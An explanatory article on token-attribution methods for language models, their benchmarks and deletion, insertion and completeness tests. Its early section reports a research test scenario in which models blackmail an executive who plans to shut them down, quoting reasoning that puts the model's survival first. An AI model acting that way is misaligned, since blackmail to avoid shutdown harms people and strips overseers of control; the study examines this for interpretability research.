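*Forking Fast* (2026) tries to find these forks with fewer samples. The outcome probabilities tend to stay flat or drift slowly over long stretches and then change sharply, but with few samples a sharp change is hard to distinguish from noise. If the true probability of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 10 samples has a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 100 samples, the standard error is still 5 points.

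*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers argue that a single reasoning text is not enough to understand what caused a decision. Their main example is a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence.

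Some of the texts contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like an explanation for the blackmail. To test this, the researchers measured how much removing a sentence changed the outcomes, using KL divergence. A model often repeats a removed idea, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere. Removing statements about self-preservation had almost no effect, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, this would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

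Macar and colleagues don't consider this proof that self-preservation plays no role, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that happens inside it. They also started only from texts that ended in blackmail. But the experiment shows that a prominent sentence in one completion can have little influence on what the model usually does.

They also studied how a model decides whether to invite job applicants to an interview. On eight prompts they chose because the answers varied, the model said yes 46% of the time on average. A map of one "yes" would therefore explain only one of two roughly equally likely answers. Changing the applicant's name to suggest a different ethnicity and gender changed which arguments the model tended to write, such as that a candidate was overqualified. On average, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision,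 though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning, so someone reading a single completion would probably miss the pattern.

Most of these experiments measure the influence of the model's own sentences, not of the prompt. One could apply the same approach to prompt tokens, but it would take a lot of computation. For a 30-token prompt, suppressing each token in turn and generating 20 completions each time would require 600 completions.

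The average derived earlier takes less computation to estimate, because it needs completions only from the normal model. The analyst samples 20 completions and scores each one with AtMan, which takes 620 runs. Each run can score a whole text at once, whereas writing a new text of 200 tokens takes 200 steps. The differences between the 20 maps also show how much any one of them depends on chance. But the scores don't show what the model would write if "small" were left out. To find out whether it would recommend a dog, a parrot or a bigger flat, the analyst has to let it write new replies.

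## How can either kind of explanation be tested?

Researchers test attribution maps in two main ways. Some compare a map with the parts of the input that annotators marked as relevant, which shows whether the map looks sensible to people. Others change the input and measure the effect on the model's output. This second method is needed to test faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what drives the model. A faithful map can disagree with the annotators, because a model may reach the right answer for a reason that no annotator would think of.

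### AtMan's benchmarks

The main tests of AtMan, from 2023, measured how well its explanations agreed with annotations. Deiseroth and colleagues tested it with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, on the questions in SQuAD, and with MAGMA on the photographs in OpenImages.

Let *x*<sub>*i*</sub> be the score of token *i*, and let *y*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the token is labelled and 0 if it isn't. The two measures were

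$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\max_i(x_i)\,\sum_i y_i}.$$

The comparison with attention rollout used the same precision measure. Recall is the average score of the labelled tokens divided by the highest score on the map. The table gives percentages. The researchers call the method that combines attention with gradients "Chefer." The last row shows a map that gives every token the same score, and its values follow from the formulas and the average size of the labels.

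| Method | SQuAD precision | OpenImages precision | OpenImages recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 | 15.7 |
| Chefer | 72.7 | 58.3 | 11.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 | 10.7 |
| Equal scores | about 2 | about 56 | 100 |

On SQuAD, AtMan and Chefer were almost level, and both did far better than a baseline that gives every part of the input the same score. AtMan's lead was larger on photographs. Recall means little by itself on the photographs, because that baseline would get perfect recall.

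When Deiseroth and colleagues moved from the 6-billion-parameter MAGMA to versions with 13 and 30 billion, AtMan's precision on photographs fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8 and then 63.6. Over the same three sizes, the model's accuracy on a standard test of questions about images rose from 60.0 to 64.2. They say they don't expect agreement with people to grow with model size. Their figures don't show whether the larger models' maps were less faithful.

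### What the benchmarks used as the target

It is hard to tell from the paper whether these scores are for chosen-target or own-completion explanations. In the section on SQuAD, Deiseroth and colleagues describe applying the methods to the model's "generations", but then average the scores over the tokens of the "target label". In two appendices, they describe computing scores for target tokens. In another, they state that all experiments ran in the generative setting and refer to the remark about "global explanations". In their code's README, they write that AtMan measures the change in log-probabilities on the target tokens.

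The target was most likely the dataset's own answer, scored with teacher forcing. If so, the two kinds of map would be the same whenever GPT-J's own answer was identical to the label. The researchers don't report how often that happened or give a separate score for the "global" version.

The benchmarks therefore provide no evidence that a completion's map shows the model's general focus. They would provide little evidence even if every target had been a completion because, as with rollout, they score a map only on how well it marks the label. Suppose the paragraph contains "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1988", the question is when the bridge opened, and the label is "1932". The model needs the word "opened" to pick the right year, so a faithful map should give that word some credit, but any credit it gets lowers the map's precision.

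### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks whether the tokens with high scores really matter to the model. It works as follows:

1. Compute the map and rank the tokens by score.
2. Remove the highest-ranked token, for example by replacing its embedding with zeros, and record the probability of the target.
3. Remove the next token as well, record the probability again, and continue down the ranking.
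4. Average the recorded probabilities, which gives roughly the area under the curve. A lower average is better, because it means that the probability fell early.

An insertion test starts with all the tokens removed and puts them back in the same order. Here a higher average is better.

For the target "fries" after "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppose that one map ranks "burgers" first, then "eat", then "Ben", and that another map has the opposite order. With invented probabilities, and leaving the other words in place, the tests give:

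| Test and order | Start | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: burgers, eat, Ben | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Deletion: Ben, eat, burgers | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Insertion: burgers, eat, Ben | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Insertion: Ben, eat, burgers | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The map that ranks "burgers" first scores best on both tests. The first and last rows contain the same four numbers in reverse because inserting tokens from the top of a ranking produces the same prompts, in reverse order, as deleting them from the bottom. An insertion test therefore checks whether the tokens at the *bottom* of the ranking are unimportant.

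The insertion and deletion tests can disagree when a prompt states the same fact twice, because inserting either statement immediately restores the answer, while deleting only one may change nothing. Any deletion also damages the text, and comparing the map with random orderings helps account for this.

### Matching the test to the question

Nguyen's rule for testing any of these maps is to change only the parts of the input that could receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and re-score the quantity the map explains.

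| Question | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompt words support a chosen target? | The prompt | The probability of that target |
| Which prompt words support the completion? | The prompt | The probability of the original completion |
| Which earlier words support the next token? | The prompt and the generated prefix | The probability of that token |

Deleting "chien" from "Le chien est noir" would be a fair test of a map that assigns credit to the French words, but not of a map that covers only the English prompt, because "chien" isn't among the words it ranks.

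Applying the rule to a whole completion means scoring the *original* text after each change to the prompt, as the tests of CAGE did. Nguyen points out that letting the model write a new answer, though it seems more natural, tests something different.

Suppose a prompt is "Answer in one word. What is the capital of France?" and the model writes "Paris" with a probability of 0.95. Without the first sentence, it would probably write "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of starting with "Paris" might fall to 0.10. The loss of the original answer rises by ln(0.95/0.10) = 2.25, so the instruction gets a high score. Someone who compared the meaning of the two answers would conclude that the instruction made no difference. Both results are correct, because the score measures the probability of the original text and the comparison considers only the fact it conveys.

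Regeneration can also miss an effect. If another change to the prompt lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.55, greedy decoding would still produce "Paris".

A valid deletion test checks whether a completion's map explains that one text. The map can therefore pass without showing anything about other replies, so passing doesn't establish the "general focus" reading, which is about what the model tends to write.

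### Completeness

Some researchers judge an attribution method by its mathematical properties instead of by experiment. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, as those of Integrated Gradients are meant to:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0).$$

If the logit of "barking" is 5 with the real prompt and 1 with the baseline, the scores should add up to 4. If they add up to 3, the completeness error is 1, or 25% of the change.

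Completeness doesn't measure whether the right tokens get the credit. A method that always gave all 4 points to the first token would be complete, but would almost always be wrong. Doubling every score in a good map would make it incomplete without changing the ranking of the tokens.

Nguyen found large errors with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small networks, called experts. As the input moves along the path from the baseline, the model may suddenly switch experts, which causes a jump in the output that gradients don't capture.

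In a test on 60 questions, the median error was 56% of the change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the choice of experts fixed, the error fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Switching between experts therefore caused much of the error, though not all of it.

Despite these errors, the maps did fairly well in deletion and insertion tests. Nguyen tested local next-token maps and changed 12 positions per test. The maps beat the average of five random orderings for 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion. The correlation between a map's completeness error and its advantage over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Maps with larger errors tended to do slightly worse, but the error poorly predicted which maps did well.

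Nguyen concludes that judging the maps by completeness would reject rankings that the tests show to be correct. "Correct" is too strong, because a random ordering is easy to beat. Ranking the most recent words first might also do well, without any attribution method. The tests covered only single tokens, so they don't show how well Integrated Gradients explains a whole completion.

### The impossibility theorem

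Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing on certain practical tasks, such as finding out whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore or advising someone what to change to get a different decision. As Nguyen summarizes the result, it applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linearity lets an analyst add up single-token maps to explain a completion.

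A function of one variable shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be *x* = 0 and the real input *x* = 2. One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps rising. Another's rises from 0 to 2 by the halfway point, falls to 1 at *x* = 2 and keeps falling. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so a complete method has to give *x* a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing *x* a little further raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the score can't be used to predict the direction of the change.

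The theorem shows that a high score from one of these methods isn't enough to predict how an arbitrary model would respond to a change in the input. A method can still work well on a particular model and task, and experiments can show whether it does.

The theorem as Nguyen describes it doesn't cover AtMan, because AtMan isn't complete. It can give low scores to two tokens that carry the same decisive information. Nguyen adds that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE either, because the method isn't complete there. Falling outside the theorem is not a reason to trust either method's maps. AtMan's score correctly measures the effect of suppressing one token, since that is how AtMan computes it, but using the score to predict the effect of rewriting the prompt needs a separate test.

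### HETA and its benchmark

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, introduced both a new attribution method and a new benchmark. HETA explains a single target token and gives prompt token *i* the score

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

*M*<sub>*i*</sub> is the token's share of the attention flowing to the target's position. *S*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how strongly the target's log-probability curves when the token's embedding changes, which can reveal an effect even where the ordinary gradient is zero. *I*<sub>*i*</sub> is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the token. The researchers set β and γ to 0.5. All the terms are zero or positive, so HETA can't show that a token makes the target less likely.

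The benchmark contains 2,000 paragraphs, each of which joins a passage from a story to a passage from a science dataset and ends with a science question. In one example, a story about a woman returning to her village after a storm is followed by a passage stating that photosynthesis takes place mainly in leaves. The methods have to explain the first token of the answer, "leaves". GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed to answer each question, and the benchmark keeps those that both marked. When two experts labelled 200 of the examples by hand, about 93% of the models' labels proved correct.

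The benchmark score, DSA, is the credit on the labelled science tokens minus the credit on the story, after the credit for the paragraph is scaled to add up to one. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, and ContextCite scored between −0.18 and −0.09.

HETA's scores are impossible under this definition. Its attributions are never negative, so the highest possible score is 1, when all the credit falls on labelled tokens. Negative attributions would make scores near 5 possible (raw values of 3 on the labelled tokens and −2 on the story add up to 1, and their difference is 5), but HETA doesn't produce them. Dividing each attribution by the largest one instead of the total could explain the results, because each labelled token could then contribute up to 1, but that is not the stated procedure.

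The other results also suggest a problem of scale. Of the ten methods in the comparison, five score between −0.52 and −0.09 on every model, and five score above 2. Perhaps the two groups' attributions were on different scales, in which case the sizes of the gaps would be meaningless.

Even with correct arithmetic, the benchmark would underrate ContextCite, mainly because ContextCite scores whole sentences while the labels mark only a few tokens. Suppose ContextCite gives 75% of the credit to a science sentence of 15 tokens, three of them labelled, and 25% to the story. If we spread the sentence's credit evenly over its tokens, the labelled ones get 0.15 in total, and the DSA score is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, even though ContextCite gave most of the credit to the right sentence. Having to explain a single token is less of a problem, because ContextCite can take any part of a response as its target.

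A deeper problem is that DSA measures agreement with labels. Many models could answer that photosynthesis takes place in leaves even without the science passage. If one does, a faithful map would give the passage little credit, as AtMan's did when a model answered "Italy" from general knowledge. DSA scales up the passage's remaining credit and lowers the map's score if that credit falls outside the labels.

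Pramanik and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests with GPT-J on another dataset, where the methods have to recognize related words across distracting sentences. Higher numbers are better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GiLOT | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ContextCite | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.42 |

HETA still comes first, narrowly ahead of GiLOT, and ContextCite is not far behind. These figures are more believable than the DSA scores, but the same results contain another inconsistency. Deleting the highest-ranked tokens first gives 44.0 for HETA and 41.7 for ContextCite, and deleting the lowest-ranked first gives 40.2 and 42.5. Subtracting the second score from the first gives 3.8 for HETA and −0.8 for ContextCite, but the column for the gap between the two curves lists positive numbers for both.

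When a target has several tokens, HETA adds up its scores for each one, much as AtMan does for a completion. In a test of how well the top tokens matched the labels, this version scored an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.55 for ContextCite. The labelled answer spans average only 2.3 tokens, so the result doesn't show how well HETA would work on a long reply.

### A test of general focus

The "general focus" reading makes a prediction that a test could check. If a completion's map shows what the model focuses on in general, changing the parts of the prompt with high scores should have the most effect on *new* completions. One could test this as follows:

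1. Choose prompts to which the model gives varied replies. Sample one completion for each prompt and compute its map, with one score per sentence or phrase.
2. Remove or reword one part of the prompt at a time. Sample 50 new completions from each edited prompt and two batches of 50 from the original.
3. Measure how much the replies to each edited prompt differ from the replies to the original. The difference between the two original batches shows how much of this is chance.
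4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sizes of the map's scores and the measured effects.

For a prompt of ten sentences, this takes 600 new completions. Like Rauba and colleagues' comparison of embeddings, the measure in step 3 should treat different wordings of the same reply as similar. Step 4 ignores the signs of the scores because a strongly negative score, such as the score of "small" for the reply "A dog", also predicts a large change.

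The test should include other maps for comparison, especially the average map over 20 completions. Suppose someone asks for a pet recommendation and adds, "If you suggest a dog, choose a breed that doesn't shed." If the sampled reply recommends a cat, its map will probably give this sentence a low score. But the sentence could change the breed in every reply that recommends a dog, and the average map should show that.

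If the single map predicts the effects about as well as the average map, one completion is enough to show the model's general focus on that prompt. If only the average map predicts them well, the method works but one completion is too small a sample. If both fail, suppressing tokens is probably a poor guide to what happens when someone edits a prompt. The comparison should also include a ranking of the sentences by length, because removing a long sentence may change the replies more, regardless of what it says.

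The MExGen experiments came close to part of this test, because they also checked maps based on log-probabilities against how similar newly written text was to the original answer. But they used only one original answer, so the results show how well a map predicts departures from that answer, which may differ from how well it predicts changes across the whole range of replies.

The same samples can test chosen-target explanations. If the target is "cat", removing the highest-scoring parts of the prompt should reduce how often the model recommends a cat more than removing other parts does. This would also show whether a target's probability at one position reliably predicts what the model ends up writing. Aleph Alpha says its explanations help users understand why a model generated a particular completion, and re-scoring that completion is enough to test this claim. Sampling takes more compute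 and is needed only if someone wants to use an explanation to improve a prompt or predict the next reply.
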